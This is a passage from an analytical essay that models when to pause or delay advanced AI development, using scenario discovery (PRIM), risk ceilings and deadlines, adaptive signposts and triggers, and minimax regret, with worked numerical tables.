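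In a further test on a model of the European energy transition, ter Horst found that HHCART(D)'s long formulas amounted to one-parameter rules. This is decent evidence against HHCART(D), but not against sloping boundaries in general. Neither shape used in the reported comparison resembles the curved corner where a delay policy fails, and that comparison left out PCA-PRIM. An analyst studying a delay policy would probably do best to stay with PRIM, plot the result, and add a ratio such as h/r where the plot suggests one.

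### Combinations that may be impossible

Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, observes that the usual algorithms have trouble identifying interactions and dependencies between a model's inputs. The futures used so far combine every background hazard with every risk-reduction rate, as though the two were independent, but they may well have a common cause.

Bostrom suggests that systems close to superintelligence might raise the background hazard, and he thinks any dramatic change in death rates around that time is more likely to be an increase. He also expects safety research to speed up when researchers can study the real system and use it as an assistant. If both happened, the hazard h and the rate of safety progress r would rise together. The reported failure box combines high hazard with slow safety progress, so it might then describe conditions that can't occur together.

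Suppose, for example, that a hazard above 0.03 arises only when such systems exist, and that safety progress is at least 0.05 a year whenever they do. This rules out eight of the 100 futures, all of them failures inside the box. The box's density falls from 67% to 50%, and its coverage from 84% to 73%. The policy now looks safer, although its results in the remaining futures are the same.

The correction is less plausible on the person-affecting view, where most of the hazard is ordinary ageing and disease. These don't depend on AI, so a high h can easily coincide with slow safety progress. Other shared causes would have the opposite effect to the correction, making the failure corner more likely. For example, a war could raise the background hazard while pushing AI work into secret military programmes, where safety research might be worse.

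The two effects may also last for different lengths of time. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to last weeks or months, and the slower stage after it about a year, but the extra danger may not end on the same schedule. Suppose h is 0.04 throughout, r is 1 for the first year and 0.03 afterwards, and the transition risk starts at 50%. A ten-year wait then succeeds with probability 0.58, which beats launching at once, but a one-year wait succeeds with probability 0.78. The dependence has removed a failure by the baseline standard, but the ten-year wait is far too long and fails badly under a regret limit of 0.05.

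The analyst can handle such dependence by sampling the common cause, such as the date when near-transition systems arrive, and calculating h and r from it. If people can't agree on how the parameters are linked, the analyst can use a cruder check, which is to delete the disputed combinations and run PRIM again. If a box disappears, it depends on those combinations, and people should debate whether they are possible before changing the policy because of that box.

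### Side effects that the model leaves out

Every future comes from the same model, so resampling cannot reveal an effect the model omits. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and the formula for P(T) leaves out nearly all of them. Three of the missing effects are fairly easy to add: the pause could become permanent, development could move elsewhere, and computing power and better algorithms could accumulate and make the later step riskier.

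Take a 20-year wait with h = 0.001, r = 0.03 and a starting risk of 50%. The chance of surviving the wait is 98%, and the transition risk falls to 27%, so the chance of success is 0.711, compared with 0.5 for launching at once. Now let z be the probability that the pause never ends. If the post-transition value is very large, a permanent pause is worth almost nothing by comparison, and the chance of success becomes

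(1 - z) × 0.711

This falls below 0.5 when z exceeds about 30%. If the analyst samples z evenly between 0 and 50%, the wait fails in about 41% of futures with these hazards, compared with none in the original model.

It may be more natural to think of permanence as a yearly risk that the pause hardens into a ban. The break-even point then depends on the length of the wait:

| Wait | Chance of success if the pause ends on time | Break-even chance of permanence | Equivalent yearly rate |
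|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.623 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 20 years | 0.711 | 30% | 1.8% |
| 40 years | 0.816 | 39% | 1.2% |

A longer wait achieves more if it ends, so a higher total risk of permanence is acceptable, but the acceptable risk in each year is lower. When V is very large, this yearly risk has the same effect as background hazard, so the analyst can add it to h. Even a 1% yearly risk shortens the best wait from 91 years to 21.

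These thresholds assume that a permanent pause is as bad as a catastrophe. With h at 0.001, a civilisation that never makes the transition still has an expected 1,000 years ahead. If V is 10,000 years, the break-even chance of permanence for the 20-year wait rises from 30% to 35%. If V is below 2,000 years, launching at once is worth less than 1,000 years, so a permanent pause is better and no value of z makes the wait fail. People who disagree about whether permanence is a serious objection may therefore be disagreeing about V.

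When development moves elsewhere, the harm depends on who launches instead. If a less careful developer's launch would have a 30% chance of success, waiting 20 years is no longer better than launching today once the chance of that developer launching during the wait exceeds about 51%. If that developer would do no worse than a launch today, waiting is still better, however likely the rival launch is.

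The model can represent accumulated computing power as a multiplier on the transition risk when the pause ends. That risk would have to rise from 27% to 49% before the 20-year wait did worse than launching at once. The wait would also stay ahead if there were a 20% chance that the pause became permanent, or if the final transition risk rose by 40%. But together these two side effects reduce its chance of success to 0.483, which is worse than launching at once. An analyst who tested the side effects one at a time would miss this failure, so it is better to vary them all at once and use PRIM to find the combinations that cause failure.

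### Whether good enforcement avoids these effects

Supporters of a pause reply that most of the side effects on such lists would come from a failed pause, such as one where work continues in secret or in another country. They argue that a proper pause would also cover progress in chips and algorithms, so no dangerous stock of computing power would build up. They add that governments already control nuclear material without creating a totalitarian world, and that large data centres are no harder to control at present.

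Some proposals include these safeguards. Bostrom describes the global ban advocated by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which would cover advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Sceptics doubt that governments would agree to so much, since chips have many other uses and every country has a reason to stay outside the treaty or cheat.

Bostrom concedes that a verified international ban might avoid the shift to military projects that a single country's moratorium could cause. But he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. Supporters answer that a global pause would have no fixed length and would end when there was broad agreement that the technology was safe or that the risk was worth taking. This is a reasonable condition, but if agreement never comes, the pause is permanent. Yudkowsky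 and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

The model can make this disagreement more specific. Suppose a loosely enforced 20-year pause always ends on time but lets computing power accumulate, which raises the final transition risk by 40%. Its chance of success is then 0.604. Strict enforcement prevents the accumulation and restores the chance of success to 0.711 if the pause ends. Strict enforcement is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than about 15 percentage points to the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Nobody has measured that chance, so it should be one of the sampled parameters, with a range wide enough to include both sides' estimates.

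## An exact failure boundary: risk ceilings and deadlines for AI

The model of the ten-year wait had just a few unknowns, and a line of algebra gave the exact failure boundary that PRIM could only approximate. Gan's model of AI development is much more detailed, but algebra also gives part of its failure boundary. If the productivity of safety research is below a certain threshold, no delay policy can keep both danger and delay within their limits.

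### Four ways to slow AI development

The policies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026 for regulating American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. A regulator could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Alternatively, it could set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the work they did under the safety minimum. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then have to share the results with its competitors.

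Alternatively, companies could use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option is a risk ceiling, where independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates and the government would cap it at, say, a 1% existential risk per month. The AI Futures Project thinks a ceiling would be the best of the four options if the government ran it well, but also the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

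The time available for any of this depends on foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates, however, that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

### A model with two promises

Gan models the transition as the period in which one leading developer goes from an AI that fully automates software engineering to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months.

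Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer devotes half of it to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Better models speed up capability research, so the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

monthly hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(-S)

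These are the state and step hazards described earlier. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard at any given capability and pace. The unknown parameter is a, the productivity of safety research, which acts much like the risk-reduction rate r in the simpler formulas. At the fitted value, a = 1, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

The regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling of 0.0492, which is about 1.6% per company if there are three. It also sets a deadline, promising that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival could overtake the developer at any level. A policy fails if it breaks either promise. The model omits background hazard from other causes, so the deadline is the only thing in it that counts against waiting.

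A strategy can stay within the risk ceiling and meet the deadline and still be unsafe. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for the full 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%.

### The boundary that no rule can cross

Gan derives the necessary condition from the last moment of development, when the model is most dangerous.

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so S must reach at least ln 57, or 4.05. That is 5.8 halvings.
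2. Safety knowledge can grow only so fast. Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute share. Raising the safety share from 5% to 100% therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. At the fitted productivity, S then grows by 0.236 a month, and each halving takes 2.9 months.
3. Reaching 4.05 at that speed takes at least 17.2 months.
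4. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the 18 months at full speed and 12 months of delay. If productivity is a times the fitted value, the minimum learning time is 17.2/a months, which fits into 30 only if a is at least 0.57.

In general form, with D for the final model's unprotected hazard, c for the ceiling, g for the fastest monthly learning at the fitted productivity and M for the months available, the condition is

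a ≥ ln(D/c) / (gM)

Below this value, pausing earlier or later, reordering the research or slowing down gradually cannot help, because the knowledge takes longer to produce than the deadline allows. A policy can meet the condition and still fail, because the condition assumes that all compute goes to safety research for the whole 30 months, which leaves none for building the final model.

### Learning first, then replaying development

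To find out how much productivity is enough, Gan constructs a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all compute into safety research and makes no capability progress. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can do the same capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The remaining 87.5% goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

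Under this policy, the developer can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that productivity, the year of learning builds 1.96 units of knowledge and the replay adds 2.78. The total of 4.74 exceeds the 4.05 in the necessary condition because the developer is also training stronger models at full pace. That training doubles the hazard at the end, so the developer needs enough extra knowledge to halve it once more.

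At its productivity limit of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with about 88% at full speed under Gan's formulas. The fitted full-speed case has a lower risk, 75%, but assumes a different productivity. Under learn-then-replay, customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a version that gives up less service is enough. It learns for only 7.5 months, keeps serving some customers during the replay, and loses 4.1% of five-year services. Its risk at the fitted productivity is also 8%, while the full version's would be 2%.

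Between 0.57 and 0.69 the answer is open. Gan has neither a policy that works there nor a proof that none exists.

### How the four proposals compare

Gan devised learn-then-replay, and also tests the AI Futures Project's four options, adjusting each to use the full year of delay. The figures below show how many percentage points the probability of catastrophe falls from its full-speed level of 75%. A minus sign means the risk rises.

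| Option | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Productivity triples as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | -12.1 | 18.9 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | -24.5 | 65.0 |

The risk ceiling, the AI Futures Project's preferred option, does much worse than minimum compute shares in the first two cases. The Project argues that these fixed shares gain most of their extra time at low capability, whereas time is worth more late in development, when smarter AIs can help with safety. In Gan's baseline, early time is worth more because early knowledge protects every later model and safety research never becomes more productive. If that productivity triples during development, the ceiling does slightly better than the shares. The dispute is therefore mostly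 about whether good safety research has to wait for better models.

When safety research is weak, a ceiling can increase the total danger. It keeps the hazard low in each month but prolongs development, and the danger adds up over the extra months. If the regulator keeps the original ceiling instead of adjusting it to the deadline, the delay is 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. With fixed compute shares, productivity affects the risk but not the dates.

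### Judgements, not estimates

The 18 months, the three companies, the year of delay and the 75% risk all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about both how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to make safe. In the same example, regulation cuts the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan infers the fitted productivity from that drop by treating the regulation as a 12-month pause during which compute stays constant. The "fitted value" in "0.57 of the fitted value" therefore rests on the project's judgement about risk.

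The boundary is sensitive to that judgement. If the AI Futures Project had said that regulation would cut the risk only to 60%, refitting the model with the ceiling still at 0.0492 would give a minimum learning time of about 31.5 months. No rule could then meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline, even at the fitted productivity.

Gan reruns the analysis with other assumptions. Productivities in this table are multiples of each version's own fitted value.

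| Version | Below this, every rule fails | From here up, learn-then-replay works |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Safety productivity triples as capability rises | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early safety knowledge is lost by the end | 0.49 | 1.07 |

Slower development makes the promises a little easier to keep, because it leaves more time to learn. But it also means that learn-then-replay loses 43% of five-year services, because customers get nothing for the first 48 of the 60 months.

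The result for lower full-speed risk is less reassuring than it looks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats a full-speed risk of 75% as the upper end of a range and 25% as a lower case. The boundary holds at 25%, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, the necessary condition would be much weaker, at 0.35 instead of 0.57.

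The two changes to the safety technology have the largest effect, mainly by widening the range in which the answer is open. If early knowledge fades, learning first is a poor strategy, and the policy works only if productivity is above the fitted value. Even so, the necessary condition gets slightly weaker, because Gan rescales the dangers to keep the full-speed risk at 75%. With less knowledge surviving to the end, the final model has to be less dangerous to begin with.

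### What the proof covers and what it leaves out

Gan's derivation covers every possible rule, including those nobody has thought of, and every productivity below the boundary. A sampled failure map shows only how the tested policies performed in the sampled futures. Even if every tested policy failed, a better one might still exist.

But the proof gives the lowest workable productivity only when everything else is fixed, and the sensitivity checks mostly change one assumption at a time. Two changes that are harmless separately can cause failure together, as with the side effects of a pause.

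The figures below, from a small calculation, suggest what a joint analysis might find. The calculation extends Gan's formula for learn-then-replay to combinations of three assumptions: the months of delay available, the share of early knowledge that survives to the end, and the speed of compute growth. Each figure is the lowest productivity at which the policy works, with the ceiling still at 0.0492 and the full-speed path unchanged.

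| Delay available | Knowledge that survives | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | all | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 12 months | half | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 6 months | all | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 6 months | half | 1.38 | 1.49 |

If productivity is 1.2 times the fitted value, the policy still succeeds if either the available delay or the early knowledge is halved, but not if both are. Compute growth seems to matter little, but this table treats the available delay as independent of it, which is probably wrong.

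*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the rival directly. A rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its early progress comes from the leader's methods, and fewer of these are left to adopt as the gap closes. If both countries pause, compute keeps accumulating, and after 24 months a rival that secretly resumed would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Fast compute growth therefore makes the replay cheaper but leaves less time for it.

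A rival that had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research would catch up 4.4 months after the start. With that deadline, the necessary condition rises to 0.77, and learn-then-replay requires productivity slightly above the fitted value.

This makes the source of the rival's progress important, because two rivals with the same lag today could allow very different amounts of delay if one relies more on the leader's work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. They separate China's own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, for example by training models on the outputs of American ones.

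### A sampled study of the same promises

A sampled study could use Gan's equations as they stand and draw perhaps 10,000 futures by Latin hypercube sampling. Suitable inputs would be:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Productivity of safety research | 0.1 to 2 times the fitted value, on a logarithmic scale |
| Early knowledge that survives to the end | 25% to 100% |
| Growth in safety productivity during development | none to threefold |
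| Time for compute to double | 3 to 24 months |
| Length of full-speed development | 9 to 36 months |
| Rival's lag at the start | 4 to 8 months |
| Share of the rival's progress that comes from the leader | 0% to 94% |
| Compute spent on capability research at full speed | 35% to 75% |

Most of these limits are values that Gan or the AI Futures Project tries separately. The range for research spending is wide because the evidence varies widely. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The table omits the rival's catch-up time because the model should calculate it in each future from the rival's lag, the sources of its progress and compute growth.

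The study would test learn-then-replay and the AI Futures Project's four options. A policy would fail if the monthly hazard ever exceeded 0.0492 before development was complete, or if any level of capability arrived later than the deadline set by the rival's catch-up time. The analyst would record whether each failure broke the risk ceiling or the deadline, and mark separately the futures in which productivity is too low to meet the necessary condition, since no change of policy can fix those. The run would be worth repeating with other ceilings, and with both of Gan's ways of handling danger when productivity changes. At half the fitted productivity, the original ceiling lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if the models' dangers stay fixed, but raises it by about 7 if the full-speed risk stays at 75%.

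The analyst should also record the total risk from both countries, because a policy could keep both promises and still make the world more dangerous. When Gan adds a racing rival, a ceiling that cuts the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. Slowing down late in development lets the rival draw level while its own, less careful program is at its most dangerous. (This assumes that the danger ends everywhere when either country finishes.)

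The output would be a failure map for each policy, with the coverage and density of every box. For learn-then-replay, the small calculation above suggests a box where catch-up time is short and early knowledge survives poorly, even at productivities well above the fitted value. Gan's algebra would still help the search, because the analyst could give PRIM an extra parameter, the minimum learning time divided by the time available, that puts the impossible futures beyond a single threshold. The algebra would also help check the code, since a policy that appeared to succeed beyond that threshold would indicate a bug.

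## Revising the delay policy

To find out whether a revised policy would do better, the analyst runs it through the same futures and compares the two failure maps. The 100-future grid is small enough to do this by hand. As before, the transition risk starts at 50%, and a wait fails if it does worse than launching at once.

### Three waits on the same grid

| Wait | Futures in which it fails | Where the failures are |
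|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13 | h above 0.01 and r at most 0.05 |
| 10 years | 19 | h above 0.01 and r at most 0.09 |
| 20 years | 43 | h above 0.035 with any r, or h above 0.01 and r at most 0.11 |

(The failures fill only part of each corner where both parameters have a limit.)

The 10-year wait fails in every future where the 3-year wait fails, and the 20-year wait fails in every future where the 10-year wait fails. The 20-year wait fails in all 30 futures with a background hazard h above 0.035, however fast safety research goes, because the chance of surviving 20 years at that hazard is below 50%. The equivalent hazard for a 10-year wait is 0.069, which is outside the grid, so within the grid the 10-year wait fails only when a high hazard coincides with slow progress.

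The 20-year wait's failures are therefore easier to describe. Of the 40 futures in which h exceeds 0.03, 36 are failures, and this single condition has a coverage of 84% and a density of 90%. Someone who supports a 20-year wait mainly has to argue that the hazard is low, while someone who supports a 10-year wait can argue either that the hazard is low or that research is fast.

The shortest wait, one day, fails in only 12 futures, but that doesn't make it the best choice, because it achieves almost nothing in the other 88. The 3-year wait also looks poor in future A, the quiet world with slow research from the earlier example, where it gives a 54% chance of success when 88% was possible.

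### Turning the date into a rule

Futures A to D show why changing the length of a fixed wait is not enough. The best wait is 91 years in A and zero in B, which has equally slow research but a much higher hazard. A policy that suits both has to respond to something that differs between them. The table gives the regret of four policies.

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 10 years | 0.260 | 0.078 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
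| Wait 20 years | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Launch once the transition risk is below 10% | 0.030 | 0.395 | 0.000 | 0.080 |
| The same, but launch at once if h exceeds 2% | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.080 |

Doubling the wait from 10 years to 20 helps in A and hurts in B. The 10% ceiling does very well in A and C, because it lets the launch date depend on the speed of research. It does very badly in B, where research takes 54 years to reach the ceiling and the civilisation probably won't survive that long.

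Adding a signpost for the background hazard fixes this failure without changing the result anywhere else, and lowers the largest regret from 0.395 to 0.080. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, distinguish the signpost, the information to track, from the trigger, the value that sets off an action agreed in advance. Here the signpost is the background hazard and the trigger is 2% a year.

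The calculation makes the very optimistic assumptions that planners learn the true hazard at the start and can exactly measure the transition risk as it falls.

The largest remaining regret is in D, where research is fast and the world is quiet, so a launch at 10% risk comes too soon. Lowering the risk ceiling to 5% cuts the largest regret to 0.033. It also lengthens the wait in A to 77 years, which is a problem if no institution can delay that long.

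### Testing the repair on the grid

A repair designed around four futures may work only in those four. On the full grid, the signpost removes most of the ceiling's failures but leaves some very bad results:

| Policy | Failures in 100 futures | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 3 years | 13 | 0.29 |
| Wait 10 years | 19 | 0.18 |
| Wait 20 years | 43 | 0.27 |
| 10% ceiling | 34 | 0.50 |
| 10% ceiling, launch at once if h exceeds 2% | 5 | 0.45 |
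| 10% ceiling, launch at once if h exceeds a third of r | 0 | 0.09 |

The five failures that remain under the 2% trigger all have slow research and a hazard a little too low to set it off. In the worst of them, h is 0.0175 and r is 0.01, so the planners wait 161 years for the ceiling and have about a 5% chance of success.

The trigger can also cause a new kind of error, launching when waiting would have been better, which doesn't show up in the comparison with launching at once. If h is 0.0225 and r is 0.19, the hazard is just high enough to force an immediate launch, with a 50% chance of success. Without the signpost, the planners would have reached the ceiling in about eight years and had a 74% chance.

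Both problems arise because a hazard of 2% is dangerous when research is slow but tolerable when it is fast, so the trigger should depend on both. Launching at once when h exceeds a third of r removes every failure on the grid and reduces the largest regret to 0.09. Raso and colleagues use the term "synergic" for indicators that planners have to read together. Their example is a flood defence that is in danger only if rainfall becomes heavier and the land absorbs less of it.

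This trigger is still tuned to a starting risk of 50%. If the risk started at 80%, the trigger would force an immediate launch, with a 20% chance of success, in some futures where waiting the optimal time would have raised that chance to about 50%. The next round of testing should therefore vary the starting risk too.

### How adaptive planning works elsewhere

Planners in other fields have used signposts for decades, particularly for water and flood defences. An adaptive plan combines actions to take now with options to use later if conditions change. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, distinguish two types. The first, in which they include RDM, protects a basic plan with monitoring and contingency measures. The second sets out alternative sequences of actions in advance, so that planners can switch when the current one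 stops working.

Either way, the warning should come before the latest date for a decision. Haasnoot and colleagues calculate this date by taking the point at which a plan will fail and subtracting the time needed to study, prepare and carry out the next action. For a delay policy, "launch at once" means launching as soon as a system is ready, so if preparation takes five years, the warning has to come at least five years before the launch is needed.

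In one well-documented example, a failure map led a Californian water agency to revise its plan. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 that relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water and ignored climate change. RAND researchers tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

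The researchers varied six uncertain factors, and the high costs came from a combination of three: at least 10% less precipitation, a drop of at least 3% in the share of precipitation that reaches the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. If any of these was absent, the plan generally did reasonably well.

The researchers then tested a version that kept the same near-term actions but added a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand exceeded a preset threshold, the agency would take corrective action. This change alone reduced the number of high-cost cases to about 30. Making every proposed improvement immediately would have been harder but would have removed nearly all of them. The agency chose the adaptive version with some early investment in recycling and in storing water for dry years, which left 25 high-cost cases.

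This is good evidence that monitoring can achieve much of what would otherwise require a larger initial commitment. The evidence applies only partly to the transition, which happens only once and whose dangers are much harder to measure than a gap between supply and demand.

Some of this revision can be automated. *Adaptive Robust Design under deep uncertainty* (Hamarat, Kwakkel and Pruyt, 2013) combines adaptive policymaking with thousands of simulated scenarios, data mining and robust optimization in a repeating cycle. According to Raso and colleagues, the 2013 paper used scenario discovery to choose the signposts but relied on expert opinion for the trigger values, which later studies tuned by optimization. In the grid above, a trigger on the wrong quantity left a regret of 0.45, which suggests why the tuning matters.

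### A short pause once the system exists

The policies so far assume steady safety progress, without the burst that Bostrom expects once researchers can study the finished system. In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and the risk falls as follows:

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
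| Moderate | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Slow | no limit | 2% | |

Nearly half the original risk disappears in the first 16 months, and much less disappears over the next five years. Bostrom calculates that the best pause in this scenario is zero if the risk starts at 1%, 3.6 months if it starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each of the positive figures coincides with the end of a stage. This suggests pausing while progress is fast and reconsidering when it slows, a rule that doesn't need an exact estimate of the starting risk.

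In Bostrom's model, if the system is still ten years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years for any initial risk from 50% to 99%. If planners can bring the system forward and the initial risk is 50%, the best strategy is to skip the ten-year wait entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Its advantage is that safety work is much more productive once the system exists.

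The first half of that advice warrants caution. In the model, the only harm from hurrying is losing the safety work that would have been done in the skipped years; hurrying doesn't make developers more careless or provoke a race. The rates of progress are also assumptions. Gan's learn-then-replay policy puts a long period of safety research first because his model has no such windfall at the end.

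The short pause also depends on the background hazard, h. Bostrom uses ordinary mortality, discounts future life by 3% a year and allows for risk aversion. If only humanity's survival matters, h is 0.001 and there is no discounting, Binder's rule gives a best wait of about 78 years for the same stages and a starting risk of 50%. The chance of success is then 88%, compared with 74% for a pause of 1.3 years. With h at 0.025, Binder's rule gives the same 1.3 years as Bostrom.

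Lowering the death rate has a smaller effect in Bostrom's own test. When the rate falls to 1/1,400 as the system arrives, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. He attributes the limited change partly to his discount rate and partly to the early safety gains. Doubling the death rate leaves the 1.3-year pause unchanged but shortens the best pause for a starting risk of 80% from 6.3 years to 2.6. The late pause is therefore fairly robust on Bostrom's view of what matters, but much less so if the distant future is given full weight.

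### Safety tests that decide the date

In Bostrom's other extension, the planners do not know how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and they consider all seven equally likely. Safety work then lowers the true risk in the stages described above. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20%, they test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They update their beliefs after each result and either launch or keep working.

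Bostrom solves this by working backwards from the end in steps of 0.05 years, finding the better choice for each date and state of belief. In the scenario from the table, the resulting rule gives an average wait of 1.4 years if the risk really started at 1%, and 8.9 years if it started at 99%. Without tests, the planners would have to launch after 3.9 years in every case.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait. In this scenario, they raise the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If risk falls by 10% a year instead of 5% during the moderate stage, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility increases in both cases, by 3.6% and 3.0% respectively. Across all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, the gain ranges from 0.06% to 3.6%.

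These gains are small partly because there are few tests. With the stages in the table, the first four tests would come after roughly two months, seven months, 1.7 years and six years, and the fifth after nearly 17 years. Bostrom also points out that the tests are not very sensitive and that real ones could help by guiding the research, an effect his model omits. The figures are weak evidence about the value of better tests.

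### When the hazard is hard to observe

Under the repaired policy, planners launched at once in future B because they knew the hazard. They could plausibly know it on the person-affecting view, where h is mostly ordinary mortality, because governments count deaths. If h is the yearly rate of extinction, nobody can estimate it by counting events. Each year that humanity survives is evidence for a lower hazard, so a record of survival can never set off the trigger, even if the hazard is 4%.

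The planners would have to use a proxy, such as the number of nuclear near misses or dangerous laboratory leaks. Raso and colleagues use floods to illustrate the difficulty. The size of a once-a-century flood is the most relevant thing to monitor, but detecting a change in it would take far too long. A statistic based on smaller floods is easier to observe but less closely related to the danger. Raso and colleagues treat the information in a signpost as the product of its relevance and observability, so a signpost that is very low in either is nearly useless.

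Some delay in detection would be tolerable. If the planners in B take ten years to recognise the hazard and then launch, their regret is 0.078, still slightly below the 0.080 in D. If they take 20 years, it is 0.174, and the signpost is no more useful in B than a fixed 20-year wait. A false alarm at the start in D would also do harm, because it would lead to an immediate launch with a 50% chance of success, compared with 89% under the ceiling.

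### When tests miss the difference that matters

The 10% ceiling has a similar problem. A system whose risk stayed at 10% would pass four tests in a row 66% of the time, and one whose risk stayed at 20% would do so 41% of the time. Four passes therefore favour a risk of 10% over 20% by only 1.6 to one, and reaching ten to one would take about 20 consecutive passes. By contrast, two passes favour a risk of 1% over 80% by more than 20 to one.

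If planners consistently mistook a 20% risk for 10%, the repaired policy's largest regret would rise from 0.080 to 0.176, about the same as for the fixed 20-year wait. A lower official ceiling could allow for such errors, but it would lengthen the wait whenever the tests were accurate.

### When nobody acts on the signal

A signpost also has to change what people do. Bostrom stresses that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results. Haasnoot and colleagues say a good signpost should convince the people responsible, as well as being measurable, timely and reliable. They note that indicators of outside conditions, such as sea level, often give earlier warning, but indicators of actual harm, such as flood damage, may be more convincing.

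Officials would find the signal in future B very hard to act on, because they would have to launch a system that has a 50% chance of causing catastrophe on the grounds that waiting is even more dangerous. Many would refuse or ask for more research. Dutch flood planners, for example, responded to signs of faster sea-level rise by commissioning further studies, but did not change or speed up their plan. A rule that permits an early launch in dangerous times also gives developers who want to launch a reason to exaggerate the danger.

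If reluctant officials in B ignore the signpost, they wait 54 years for the ceiling and have an 11% chance of success. If they are more than about 20% likely to ignore it, B again has the largest expected regret of the four futures. At 44%, the policy does no better in B than a fixed 20-year wait.

A 20-year deadline would reduce the regret in B from 0.395 to 0.174 if officials ignored the signpost but kept to it. But the deadline would also apply in A, where it would force a launch at a risk of 27% and raise the regret from 0.030 to 0.172.

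## What a failure map adds to a single robust optimum

Planners who doubt that officials would act on a signpost may prefer a fixed wait, and must then choose its length. A robust optimum, the policy that a rule such as minimax regret ranks first, gives them one answer. A small table is enough to find it for the four futures used earlier, with a starting risk of 50% and a very large post-transition value.

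| Wait | A: quiet, slow research | B: dangerous, slow research | C: moderate danger and pace | D: quiet, fast research | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| 10 years | 0.260 | 0.078 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.260 |
| 20 years | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.174 |
| 40 years | 0.067 | 0.329 | 0.102 | 0.012 | 0.329 |

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the 20-year wait. (If the wait can have any length, the answer is 19.9 years.)

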